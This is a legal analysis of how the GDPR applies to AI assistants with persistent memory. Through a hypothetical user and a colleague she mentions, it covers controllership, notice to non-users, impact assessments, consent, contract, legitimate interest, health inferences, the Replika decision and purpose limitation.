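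The CJEU reads this exemption narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, put up web pages about her fellow volunteers and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. The Court held in 2003 that the exemption did not cover publishing such information on the internet, where anyone could read it. In 2014 it refused the exemption to František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street.

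The facts of a 2018 judgment about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland are closer to the case of an assistant with memory. Members who preached from door to door wrote down the names, addresses, beliefs and family circumstances of people they met, without those people's knowledge, as a memory aid for the next visit. The Court held that this was not a purely personal activity, because preaching extends beyond the members' private sphere. It also held that the religious community could be a joint controller with its members, even if it never saw the notes, because it organised and encouraged the preaching.

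The assistant's record of Joost looks rather like those notes, but Hanneke isn't calling on strangers for an organisation. Asking for help with an awkward email is close to ordinary correspondence, and the exemption most likely covers it even though the quarrel is about work. The exemption would be harder to defend if she had the assistant compile a file of Joost's mistakes for the personnel department. It would not apply at all if she pasted in a list of tenants who were behind with the rent, because handling that list is part of her job. The housing association would normally be the controller for that data, and it would question her use of a private account.

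The household exemption does not cover the provider, which runs a business even when its customers use the system for private reasons. Recital 18 applies the GDPR to controllers and processors "which provide the means" for personal or household activities.

Responsibility is less clear if the model never leaves Hanneke's phone. PPC Land reports that experts advising the Council of Europe see a shift towards smaller models that run on the device, citing Google's move in May 2025 to let people download such models to their phones as an early example. Suppose the chats, the summary and the thyroid inference all stay on the phone, and the software's maker can't access them. Recital 18 applies only to makers that are controllers or processors, and a company that receives no data looks more like a manufacturer of paper diaries, which is neither.

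The maker of the phone's assistant is arguably a controller, because it still decides which facts the software extracts and what the software infers from them. In both the Facebook page case and the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the Court found that an organisation could be a controller without access to the data. But the education company that ran the Facebook page and the religious community were each pursuing their own aims through the processing. A maker that gets nothing back from the phone has a weaker connection to the processing, so it probably falls outside the GDPR, though the Court has not decided a case about an on-device assistant.

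Few products are likely to be that self-contained. If the phone backs up the memory to the maker's servers or passes a hard question to a larger model in a data centre, the GDPR applies to the maker again for the data it receives. A strictly local model would protect Hanneke well. It would also keep any company from holding data about Joost, but he would have nobody to complain to, since Hanneke is exempt and the maker is not a controller.

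### What the provider owes Joost

By September, an ordinary cloud-based assistant may contain a line such as "Colleague Joost takes credit for her work; she finds him intimidating." That sentence is personal data about both Hanneke and Joost. It gives only her side of a quarrel, and he has no account in which he could read it. If Hanneke had also mentioned that he was being treated for depression, the provider would be holding health data about someone who had not agreed to anything.

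Article 14 covers data a controller gets from somebody other than the person concerned. The controller must tell that person who it is, why it is using the data and on what legal ground, what kinds of data it has, where they came from and what rights the person has. If the ground is legitimate interest, it must name the interest. It must provide all this within a month, and no later than its first communication with the person if it uses the data to communicate with them. The CJEU confirmed in 2024, in a case about Hungarian Covid certificates, that Article 14 also covers data the controller generates itself, so the provider can't leave out what its software inferred about Joost.

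Taken literally, this means that each time a user mentions a new colleague, cousin or former boyfriend, the provider has a month to notify that person. No provider of a large assistant is known to do this. Three of Article 14's four exceptions don't apply here. Joost doesn't already have the information, no law specifically requires the provider to obtain his data, and no legal duty of professional secrecy covers Hanneke's complaints, as one might if she were his doctor.

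The remaining exception applies where informing people is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. If the provider has only the first name "Joost", it can't contact him. Under Article 11, a controller need not collect extra information to identify someone just to comply with the GDPR, and it would be perverse to investigate Joost to protect his privacy.

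Once Hanneke connects her mailbox, the provider has Joost's address and could easily send him a message. But Article 14 requires the controller to name its source, so Joost would learn that Hanneke had been discussing him with a chatbot. The provider could reasonably argue that telling him would betray her confidence and defeat the purpose of the service. However, European data protection authorities say in their transparency guidance that the exception this argument relies on is mainly for archives, research and statistics, and that other controllers should not routinely rely on it.

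A controller that does rely on this exemption must take other measures to protect people, including making the information public. The Irish authority's 2021 decision on WhatsApp is a precedent. WhatsApp users could upload their phone's address book, including the numbers of people who had never used WhatsApp. The company kept those numbers in coded form so that it could connect these people with their friends if they joined later. The authority fined WhatsApp €225 million for failures of transparency, including failing to inform these non-users. It wanted a public notice that non-users could easily find, but did not insist on individual letters. WhatsApp challenged the decision in court.

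A notice of this kind is probably the most Joost can expect. It might say that the provider may hold information about people whom its users mention or correspond with, and explain how to ask. This would satisfy a sensible reading of the exception but would help him little, because he has no reason to read the privacy notice of a product he doesn't use.

If an agent that writes emails uses what it remembers about Joost to draft and send him a message, this may count as the first communication with him, which is the provider's deadline for informing him. The provider would argue that the email is Hanneke's, not its own. That seems right when she reads and sends the draft herself, but less so when the agent writes to people unprompted. Such emails can also reveal remembered details about Hanneke to their recipients, and researchers have begun to measure this.

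### The Irish statement of December 2026

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) again addressed the position of people like Joost on 4 December 2026, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). The statement followed several weeks of talks with unnamed global technology companies, for which the DPC is the lead authority in the EU.

The DPC warned that an agent connected to email or direct messages gets access "on an unprecedented scale" to what may be some of the most private data about a person. People who write to that person probably don't know that the agent exists or that it may process their messages.

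Several of the companies had planned to train AI models on data that their agents or other personalised tools extracted from private messages, but they have now committed not to. The DPC stated that using people's private messages in this way breaks the GDPR and seriously invades their privacy, whether or not those people use the product. It did not explain which articles such training would breach, and it did not issue a formal decision, so there is no published reasoning to apply to other companies. The DPC said it would take further action where necessary.

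The DPC was less absolute about special category data. It told the companies not to train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which the law already required. Several companies have promised not to train on it, and talks are continuing. The DPC also reminded people that they can opt out of training. That advice is much more useful to Hanneke, who has a settings page, than to Joost.

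The statement covers only training and does not settle whether memory or personalisation is lawful. The commitments would not stop an assistant from reading Joost's emails to help Hanneke reply, or from keeping a note about him afterwards. The DPC and its counterparts in other countries will keep assessing the use of personal data for training and other issues that agents and personalised tools may raise.

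Some practices are hard to classify as either training or personalisation. If Hanneke pastes one of Joost's emails into a chat with the training setting on, his private message may reach the training data even though no agent extracted it from her mailbox. An adapter would be even harder to classify, because fitting extra weights to Hanneke's correspondence is technically training, but its purpose is to personalise the assistant for her. The DPC did not say whether its objection covers adapters. Its concern about non-users suggests that it should, because Joost's words would shape an adapter's weights too.

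### Assessing a system that keeps changing

Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Large-scale use of special category data always requires one. A popular assistant with memory almost certainly needs one, since it will hold health information about many of its users.

In the assessment, the controller describes the processing and its purposes, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, estimates the risks and sets out how it will address them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority before the processing begins. The assessment also covers risks to people who don't use the product, so it is one of the few points at which the provider has to consider Joost in advance.

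No assessment could have predicted the line about Hanneke's thyroid. But a provider could invent a thousand users with ordinary worries, run their chats through the memory system, and count how often it infers an illness and how often that inference is wrong. It could do the same count for the colleagues and relatives those users mention.

The results would go out of date quickly. OpenAI's switch from separate notes to a regularly rewritten memory gave the system more opportunities to combine facts. Connecting a mailbox brings in data about people the user has never mentioned in a chat. A more capable shared model may also draw more conclusions from the same stored conversations, even if the memory software hasn't changed. Article 35 requires a review at least when the risk changes, so if a provider assesses its memory feature only at launch, the assessment will soon no longer describe the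 system in use.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applied similar reasoning to AI agents in 2026. According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), the AEPD warned that adding an agent to a service usually changes the processing and requires the controller to review its compliance. Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* lists the threats the AEPD identified, including feedback loops and the poisoning of an agent's memory with false or malicious content.

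Many companies don't yet seem to do this well. PPC Land describes interviews that the Council of Europe's experts held with developers, regulators, start-ups and others. Several interviewees went straight to fixing risks without first estimating how likely or serious they were, and some firms treated data protection as much the same as data security. The interviews were few and mostly anonymous, so they can't show how common these problems are. Outsiders can't easily check either, because the GDPR does not require a controller to publish its assessment.

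### The Council of Europe's draft

The Council of Europe's draft guidelines are more specific about memory and agents than the GDPR is. The May 2026 version treats risk assessment as work that continues for as long as the system does. It also warns against using an assessment to legitimise what a company has already decided to build. If the company can't reduce a risk enough, it may have to redesign the system, suspend it or not start.

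Under the 26 August version, as PPC Land reports it, controllers should keep an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow in a system. Joost might appear in a saved note, a chat transcript, an index of embeddings, a temporary cache and a copy of an email. Without a list of these places, the provider can't reliably find his data. Under the draft, organisations should also be able to locate, correct and delete personal data in every layer of memory.

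Agents should have only the access that their task requires, and the controller should be able to revoke it without delay. The draft separates permission to read data from permission to create, change, send or delete it. It also warns against "open-ended access to entire mailboxes, drives, contact lists, databases or accounts". An agent looking for Hanneke's hotel booking would have access to the confirmation but not to ten years of letters from her family. Before an action with serious or irreversible effects, a human with real authority to stop it should review it.

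Persistent memory should be off by default, unless continuity serves a specified purpose and the controller has dealt with the risks. Nearly all the assistants that Jarin and colleagues list have it on. The providers could try to use the exception, since they say memory is for continuity, but whether they succeeded would depend a good deal on how specific a purpose has to be.

These guidelines interpret Convention 108+, the modernised version of a 1981 data protection treaty, not the GDPR. They would create no new obligations even under that treaty. In June 2026 the convention had 34 ratifications and had not entered into force, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) of its data protection committee's plenary meeting. The committee postponed further discussion of the guidelines to its next meetings, including a plenary planned for 18 to 20 November. It is unclear whether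 that plenary adopted them, so they are best treated as a draft. The Dutch authority could cite them as good practice if Hanneke or Joost complained, but it could not fine a provider merely for ignoring them.

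## Can consent or another legal basis cover processing that keeps changing?

As the controller of the assistant's memory of Hanneke, the provider needs a legal ground under Article 6 for everything it does with her data, and it has to choose that ground and tell her about it before it starts. For a consumer assistant, the only realistic grounds of the six are her consent, a contract with her that makes the processing necessary, and a legitimate interest that her own interests do not override. The provider can mix them, for example by relying on contract to answer her questions and on consent to remember them. But it has to choose in March, when neither the provider nor Hanneke knows that by September the system will have inferred that she may have a thyroid condition.

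### Consent to inferences that nobody has made yet

Article 4 defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. An unambiguous indication requires some action. In Planet49 (2019), the CJEU held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent. Memory that is on by default is much like a pre-ticked box, so a provider that turns it on for Europeans without asking can't be relying on consent.

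Hanneke's consent is freely given only if she can refuse without losing out. Under Article 7, it counts against the provider if she must accept unnecessary processing to get the service. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook, the CJEU held that a company's dominant position does not in itself make consent invalid, but is an important factor, and that the company has to prove that users consented freely. Users must also be able to refuse particular operations without giving up the whole service, if necessary by paying a reasonable fee for an equivalent version. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a case page from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reproduces the ruling.

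An assistant that works properly with memory switched off meets this condition fairly well. A companion chatbot may not, because someone who has talked to it for two years may accept almost any new terms if refusing means losing the chatbot's memory of them.

Consent must also be specific, so agreeing to memory does not mean agreeing to have one's data used to train a shared model. It must be informed too, which means Hanneke has to know at least who the controller is, why it wants the data, what kinds of data it will use, and that she can withdraw her consent.

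On a strict reading, consent given in March could not cover the line about her thyroid, because nobody could have told her about it then. But people agree to blood tests without knowing the results, and the GDPR requires the controller to explain its purposes and the kinds of data involved, not each fact it will learn. Unlike a memory system, though, a blood test comes with a form that names what the laboratory will measure.

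So informed consent depends on how well the notice describes the system's ability to draw conclusions. A notice saying that the assistant "remembers useful details" would not lead anyone to expect a diagnosis. Nothing prevents the provider from writing instead that the assistant may combine remarks made months apart and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the user has an illness. Few companies would want to put that on a sign-up screen, but Hanneke would then know what she was agreeing to, even though she couldn't know the result.

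Layered notices, which put a few plain sentences first and the details behind a link, make such a warning easier to read but don't make the system more predictable.

Repeated consent is a better answer to the surprise. The assistant could ask, "It sounds as if you may have a thyroid condition. Shall I remember that?" Hanneke would know what the question was about, and she could mention that the tablets are her mother's. However, the system would have to make the inference before it could ask, and making the inference is also processing. Frequent questions would also tire her. At the rate of new entries that Dash and colleagues measured, the assistant would interrupt her three times in a 33-message conversation, and she would soon be pressing "yes" without reading.

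She could instead consent to a category of use. Claude's setting for sensitive topics works roughly like this, since a user who opts in agrees to let it store a kind of information rather than a particular fact. The GDPR leaves little room for broad consent. Recital 33 lets people consent to "areas of scientific research" when researchers can't fully specify their purposes in advance, but there is no equivalent for commercial products. But a category can be fairly narrow. "Use what I tell you about my health to plan my travel" is much more specific than "personalise my experience".

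The most convincing design combines the two methods. Hanneke would first agree that the assistant may draw conclusions about her health for certain uses, and would then confirm each conclusion before the system stored it. The first agreement covers drawing the conclusions, and the confirmation addresses any she did not expect. The system could store less sensitive notes without confirmation.

Even well-designed consent can stop covering the processing when a system changes. Someone who agreed in 2024 to let an AI system keep a list of short notes about them did not obviously agree to a background process that rereads years of conversations and rewrites the whole memory. The provider would have to show what it told them at the time, and if the new process goes beyond that, it has to ask for consent again.

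Hanneke also can't consent on behalf of Joost. Whatever the assistant stores about him needs another ground.

### What happens when she withdraws

Hanneke may withdraw her consent at any time, and Article 7 requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. If she turned memory on with one tap, the provider can't make her write to its legal department to turn it off.

The provider must then stop everything that relied on her consent, including extracting new facts from her chats, rewriting the summary and retrieving old entries. Storage is also processing, so the provider cannot just stop the assistant from consulting the memory and keep the entries on a server, unless it has another legal ground for storing them. Under EDPB guidance, the provider also cannot switch to legitimate interest for the same processing after she withdraws consent, because it had told her she had a choice.

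Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing, such as the September hotel suggestion, unlawful. Nor does it recall an email the assistant has already sent. A web search based on the assistant's memory of her may still be in another company's logs. If her chats were used to train a shared model, turning off memory doesn't change that model's weights. Whether the provider must delete its old inferences about her depends on the right to erasure.

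The provider may also be able to keep her chat history, because it can argue that her contract is for an account in which she can reread old conversations. That would be reasonable as long as only she reads them. If the assistant kept searching the March and June chats for facts about her, it could make the thyroid inference again the day after she withdrew her consent to memory.

### When a contract makes personalisation necessary

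Article 6 allows processing that is "necessary for the performance of a contract" with the data subject. This basis would suit the provider, because the provider would need no separate consent and Hanneke would have no right to object.

Meta, which owns Facebook, made this argument in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. It linked people's Facebook accounts to their activity on its other services and on outside websites and apps. In 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that users had not validly consented to this and that Meta was abusing its dominant position. Meta argued, among other things, that it needed the data to give users personalised content and let them move smoothly between its services.

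Under the Court's strict test, the processing must be "objectively indispensable" for a purpose integral to what the company has promised the user, so that the company couldn't provide the main subject of the contract without it. Being useful or mentioned in the terms of service isn't enough, and there must be no workable alternative that intrudes less. If a contract covers several services that can work independently, the test applies to each separately.

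Personalised content appeared to fail this test, although the Court left the final check to the German court. The Court accepted that users find personalisation useful, but Meta could offer an equivalent social network without it. Letting users move smoothly between services also appeared to fail the test, since people can use each service independently.

*What kinds of processing are necessary for the performance or conclusion*, a legal commentary in National Law Review, raises the question of what personalisation could be indispensable if a social network's is not. One answer is the personalisation of a service that would make no sense without it. If Hanneke pays for a personal digital twin that simulates how she will respond to a treatment, the company can't supply it without data about her body.

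An assistant that people buy for its memory falls between the twin and the social feed. A general chat assistant can answer questions about coffee or word an email without remembering anything, and the off switch for memory that most providers offer is good evidence of that. But the provider could describe memory as a separate service that Hanneke has chosen, and the Court's rule about separate services would then help the provider. If she types "remember that I start work at ten", the assistant can hardly do what she asked without storing the sentence.

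This argument works best for the few entries that users ask for. For the rest, the provider would have to show that a memory service can't work unless the software automatically selects what to keep. That is easier to show for a companion chatbot whose provider promises that it will get to know its user than for an office assistant, because users expect the companion to pick things up without being told. Even then, the chatbot could ask before storing a guess about an illness, which is a workable, less intrusive alternative.

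The EDPB's 2019 guidance on contracts for online services has an example very close to Hanneke's trip. A hotel search site uses people's past bookings to build a profile of what they usually spend, then recommends hotels that fit. The EDPB says the site does not need this profile to perform its contract, because it can search by the criteria the user types in. Choosing a hotel near a pharmacy because of a thyroid problem Hanneke never mentioned is even harder to defend. But the EDPB accepts that personalisation can be an intrinsic part of some services, depending on what the company advertises and what an average user expects.

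### The legitimate interest test

Legitimate interest is the most flexible ground, and the only realistic one for what the assistant stores about Joost. To rely on it, the provider must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

The first condition is easy to meet. In 2024 the CJEU ruled that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, provided that it is lawful. The case concerned the Dutch tennis association, the KNLTB, which had passed its members' data to sponsors for money, and the Dutch data protection authority had argued that a purely commercial interest can't be legitimate. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models also gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of a legitimate interest. The provider must tell Hanneke what its interest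 is when it collects her data.

Necessity is harder to show. The provider must have no equally effective means that would restrict people's rights less. In the tennis case, the Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. An assistant is already in conversation with its user, so it could ask far more easily than the association could.

The balance depends on how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the person, and what she could reasonably expect. In the Meta case, the Court said that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. People who use an assistant with memory expect it to remember something, so its provider has a stronger case than Meta did, but the result may differ for each remembered entry.

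| Entry | Is it necessary? | Interests against it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likes emails short and polite" | Yes, if she is not to repeat it each time | Hardly any, and she would expect it | Lawful |
| "Colleague Joost takes credit for her work" | Partly, since the assistant could ask again when she needs another email | Joost doesn't know about it, though the risk is small if only Hanneke sees it | Arguable |
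| "Finds Joost intimidating" | Rarely, outside those emails | A psychological judgement that could influence unrelated advice | Doubtful |
| "Probably has an underactive thyroid" | No, because the assistant could ask what she wants from a hotel | Illness is sensitive, and the guess may be wrong | Unlawful, and Article 9 would forbid it anyway |

The provider can't work through such a table by hand for each of its users' entries. Häuselmann (2024), in the Leiden doctoral thesis *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, sees a deeper problem. A company has to know the purpose of the processing to weigh it, but when a system looks for patterns on its own, that purpose may become clear only as the system runs, and may change as it learns. Häuselmann concludes that the AI system would have to carry out the assessment itself, and doubts that it could, because AI lacks common sense.

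The doubt about common sense is less convincing now that a language model could write a sensible assessment of the thyroid entry in seconds. The company would still be responsible for the result under the GDPR, so it would have to test how well the model made these judgements and correct its mistakes.

The point about purpose is stronger, but it only partly fits Hanneke's assistant. People at the company decided that the system should help its users, but they couldn't foresee what it would conclude about each one. They can still assess types of entry in advance and set rules for them. For instance, they could let the system keep preferences about style, limit notes about colleagues to the task in which they came up, and bar guesses about health. The assessment would then cover the rules rather than each entry, and the company would need to repeat it whenever it gave the system a new source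 of data or a new use for what it remembers.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an article to the GDPR on legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI, but the current legitimate interest test has no special allowance for AI.

### The right to object

If the provider relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 gives Hanneke a right to object "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". She might explain that she often asks about her mother's illnesses and doesn't want the assistant to treat them as her own. The provider must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. She can have the provider restrict its use of the data while it considers her objection. If it uses her profile for direct marketing, she can object without giving a reason, and it must always stop that use.

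The provider must tell her about this right clearly, separately from other information, and no later than its first communication with her. A setting that lets her turn memory off without giving a reason goes further than Article 21 requires. It also helps the provider with the balancing test, because the EDPB counts an unconditional opt-out among the measures that can reduce the effect on people.

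With consent, the assistant has to wait until Hanneke agrees, but with legitimate interest it starts storing information about her without her agreement, and she has to notice and object to stop it. Joost also has the right to object, but he would first have to find out that the assistant has stored something about him.

The right to object applies only to processing based on legitimate interest or a public task. If the provider relies on contract for some entries and legitimate interest for others, Hanneke can object only to the second group, and she will need a clear privacy notice to know which entries those are.

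### How the Irish authority applies the test

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how the Irish authority supervised AI products between 2021 and 2025. Most of this work takes place outside formal investigations. Companies voluntarily bring their plans to the authority, which tries to change the design before processing starts. The report calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". It defines a legitimate interests assessment by the same three conditions and singles out children's interests as needing particular attention.

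The authority's AI work has grown quickly. At a Dublin conference in May, a deputy commissioner said the authority had dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services in those five years (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). AI now accounts for a quarter of its dealings with controllers, and 79% of those AI dealings concern generative AI. The authority expects more cases about AI agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

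In March 2025, LinkedIn told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) about its plan to train AI models on its European members' data. According to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025), the DPC got the company to narrow and justify its claim of legitimate interests, explain the training better, protect minors and offer an opt-out. These changes did not amount to approval by the DPC, which continued to monitor the company.

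Meta paused a similar plan in June 2024 after talks with the authority. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), when Meta began training in May 2025, it had clearer notices, better ways to object and technical safeguards such as output filters. The authority took X to the Irish High Court in August 2024 over the use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

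In practice, the authority treats the balance as something a company can improve by changing its product. Newman (2026), in *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*, reports that an Irish commissioner said the authority can also check whether AI developers apply the test correctly. This approach produces changes much faster than a lawsuit, and a good objection form helps most users more than a fine does. But it creates little precedent, because the authority and the company mostly share the detailed reasoning only with each other.

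The LinkedIn, Meta and X cases all concerned training shared models. The authority's December 2026 statement also covered AI agents and other personalised tools. Neither the cases nor the statement settles the outcome of the balancing test for a memory that concerns one person and affects how a product treats her.

### When an inference reveals an illness

For special category data, the provider needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis under Article 6. The Article 9 exceptions do not include contract or legitimate interest.

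Data can fall under Article 9 without stating anything sensitive. In *OT* (2022), the head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania had refused to file a declaration of interests. The declaration included the name of the person's spouse or partner, and a public ethics commission would have published part of it on its website. The CJEU held that publishing the name of a spouse or partner is processing of special category data, because readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

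*Lindenapotheke* (2024) is even closer to Hanneke's case. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because the pharmacist had not obtained customers' explicit consent to use their data. The medicines needed no prescription, and customers may have been buying them for someone else. The CJEU held that the order details were still health data because the medicines were probably, though not certainly, for the customer.

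On this reasoning, Hanneke's June question about levothyroxine is very likely health data even before the system infers anything from it. She didn't say who takes the tablets, but people who ask about a thyroid medicine often take it themselves. Her March question about sleep is less revealing, since all sorts of people wake at four. If the system combines the two and stores "probably has an underactive thyroid", that inference is almost certainly health data.

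The provider can't defend itself by showing that the inference is wrong. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. It also applies to information about someone other than the user. If the tablets belong to Hanneke's mother, the assistant may have recorded a false statement about Hanneke's health and a true clue about her mother's.

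The exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public" doesn't apply to Hanneke's question either. The Court limits it to people who have clearly chosen to show the information to an unlimited number of others, and she typed her question into a private chat. The other exceptions cover matters such as emergencies, legal claims and care by health professionals, so explicit consent is the only realistic one for a consumer assistant. Explicit consent requires an express statement that covers health data, which a person can make by, for example, ticking an empty box next to a sentence about such data.

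Under the Meta judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the entire set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. This is a further difficulty for assistants that keep whole conversations, since a year of Hanneke's chats certainly contains such an item. Taken literally, the rule would also cover ordinary email services, and no authority is known to have applied it that far. But an assistant's provider can't easily argue that it is unable to separate the data, because its language model is good at recognising text about illness.

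Providers might hope for some leniency about mistakes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, covers developers who accidentally collect some sensitive data when scraping web pages to train models. The EDPB accepts that these developers may be able to draw on a 2019 judgment about search engines, in which the Court applied the prohibition on processing sensitive data within the limits of the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The developer must have taken measures to keep such data out, and the collection must be "incidental and residual".

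This argument might work for an assistant that tried to block health inferences and let a few through, but not for one that stores them freely. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants, which is too large a share to call residual. In its earlier opinion on AI models, the EDPB avoided the subject of special category data, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *Navigating GDPR risks in AI*, so that opinion doesn't help here.

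Under the broad reading of Article 9, every clue to an illness counts as health data. Processing a shopping list or a late-night message might then require explicit consent, and users would see so many requests that they would stop reading them. This is a fair objection to extending the rule to weak clues, but it doesn't apply to the line about the thyroid, which names an illness.

### The Replika decision

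Replika, from the American company Luka, is built around a model of its user. It gives each user a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and promises to improve their mood. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked it in February 2023 and lifted the block on conditions that June. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) is its final decision on how Replika had operated up to the block.

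During the investigation, Luka said it relied on contract for the conversations and on legitimate interest for improving its language model with users' reactions and snippets of chat from which it had removed identifying details. It also said that it did not collect special category data. It argued that when users mentioned such data, they did so spontaneously, and that this amounted to explicit consent.

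That last argument has some appeal for processing a message to reply to it, because someone who tells a chatbot about depression plainly wants an answer. It is much weaker for memory, because telling a chatbot about an illness is not an express statement that the company may store the information, combine it with other remarks and use it months later.

The Garante did not rule on any of these arguments. It found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal ground for each operation. The privacy policy mentioned contract and consent only in general terms and gave no ground for developing the model. Luka's impact assessment named legitimate interest, but it was undated and did not assess the three conditions for relying on that ground.

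The Garante found other faults in the policy, including that it existed only in English and gave no storage period. Although Luka said Replika was for adults, it had no way of checking users' ages. The fine was €5 million, according to *AI*, the EDPB's short summary of the case.

By the time of the decision, Luka had fixed the first fault by listing its legal grounds in a new privacy policy. The Garante ordered it to fix the remaining problems with the policy and the age checks, and left the validity of those grounds to a separate investigation. The decision therefore establishes that a company must name a legal ground for each processing operation, but it leaves open whether contract or legitimate interest can support an AI companion's memory.

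Luka has challenged the decision in court, and the case was still pending in May 2026. The Court of Rome upheld a similar challenge in March 2026, annulling the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged breaches. Luka could make a similar argument because it told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands. The Garante rejected this because Luka gave neither a company name nor an address there. If a court accepted it, the Dutch authority would be the lead authority for Replika.

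In July 2026 the Garante fined another companion service, Character.AI, €158,000. A news agency report, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, mentions gaps in the privacy notice, a late impact assessment and weak protection of minors, but no finding about the legal basis for processing users' conversations.

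## Can a purpose be fixed in advance for a model with many uses?

Each legal basis that an assistant's provider might use refers to a purpose. Hanneke consents to processing for a purpose, and under the other bases the processing must be necessary for one. The provider therefore has to settle its purposes before it collects anything, which is awkward for a product that people use because it can help with almost everything.

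Purpose limitation requires a company to identify its purposes no later than when it collects the data, to state them clearly, and not to use the data afterwards in ways incompatible with them. The main judgment on how these rules fit together is the CJEU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*, 2022). Everything the company does with the data after collecting it is "further processing". The company has to check compatibility only if the further processing has a different purpose from the collection.

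In the update loop, only capturing Hanneke's March message counts as collection. Extracting a note from it, merging the note with others, retrieving it in September and acting on it are all further processing.

### Is "to personalise your experience" specific enough?

A purpose is specific enough if a reader can tell which uses it includes and which it leaves out. "To personalise your experience" is too vague because it covers scheduling late starts on a work trip, but also showing a mattress advert at 4:10 a.m. and charging a higher hotel price to someone who wants a pharmacy nearby.

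The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that preceded the EDPB, took the same view in 2013. According to CMO's *EU watchdog*, a news report from the time, it held that "vague or general purposes" such as "improved user experience", "marketing" and "future research" are not specific enough on their own. The Working Party was interpreting the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR kept the phrase "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes".

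How much detail a purpose needs depends on the situation. A shop that delivers vegetables hardly has to explain why it wants an address. The Working Party also let companies group related operations under one overall purpose, provided they didn't use it to cover only remotely related ones. "To remember what you tell us so that later answers suit you" could be such a purpose. It covers the late starts but not the advert or the hotel price.

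In the Working Party's view, describing a purpose badly doesn't free a company to do whatever it likes. An authority would work out the real purposes from the facts and what users could reasonably expect, so the provider couldn't defend the mattress advert by pointing to a word as vague as "personalise".

In *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor cites the 2013 opinion and asks for a separate purpose at each stage of a system's life: training, testing, fine-tuning and deployment. In one example, a developer trains a language model on public text, fine-tunes it on old recruitment files to screen CVs, and then gives it to personnel staff. Each step has its own purpose, data and risks. The Supervisor accepts that a purpose is harder to define during development because these systems are open-ended. Developers must still record what type of model they are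 building, what they expect it to do and anything they already know about the setting in which people will use it. The guidance is for the EU's own institutions, so it does not bind an assistant's provider.

Dividing a system's life into stages doesn't help much with memory, because the note about sleep, the overnight merging and the hotel suggestion are all part of deployment. A provider could follow the guidance and still have a single purpose for the entire user model, unless it also divided deployment by what the memory is for.

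### Four later uses of Hanneke's sleep data

Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one:

- the link between the two purposes
- the context in which the company collected the data, particularly its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, particularly whether they belong to a special category
- the possible consequences for the person
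- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation

In *Digi*, the CJEU said that these factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original and new purposes, and keep the new use within what people can legitimately expect. The company can skip the test if the person consents to the new use. According to recital 50, a compatible new use needs no separate legal basis.

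Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server fault in April 2018 and copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", who looks for security holes in order to report them, got access to the data of around 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi rewarded the hacker, and the Hungarian authority fined the company 100 million forints, about €248,000.

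The CJEU found a clear link between the test database and the subscription contracts for which Digi had collected the data, since errors in customer records could disrupt the service. Customers would also expect their provider to fix such errors. Creating the database was therefore probably lawful, though the Court left the final decision to the Hungarian court. Keeping the database after the tests was unlawful, and the Court treated Digi's explanation that this was an oversight as irrelevant.

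*GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a reading of the test in which the factors are only examples and meeting one may be enough. That reading seems too lenient, because the CJEU told the national court to consider all the circumstances.

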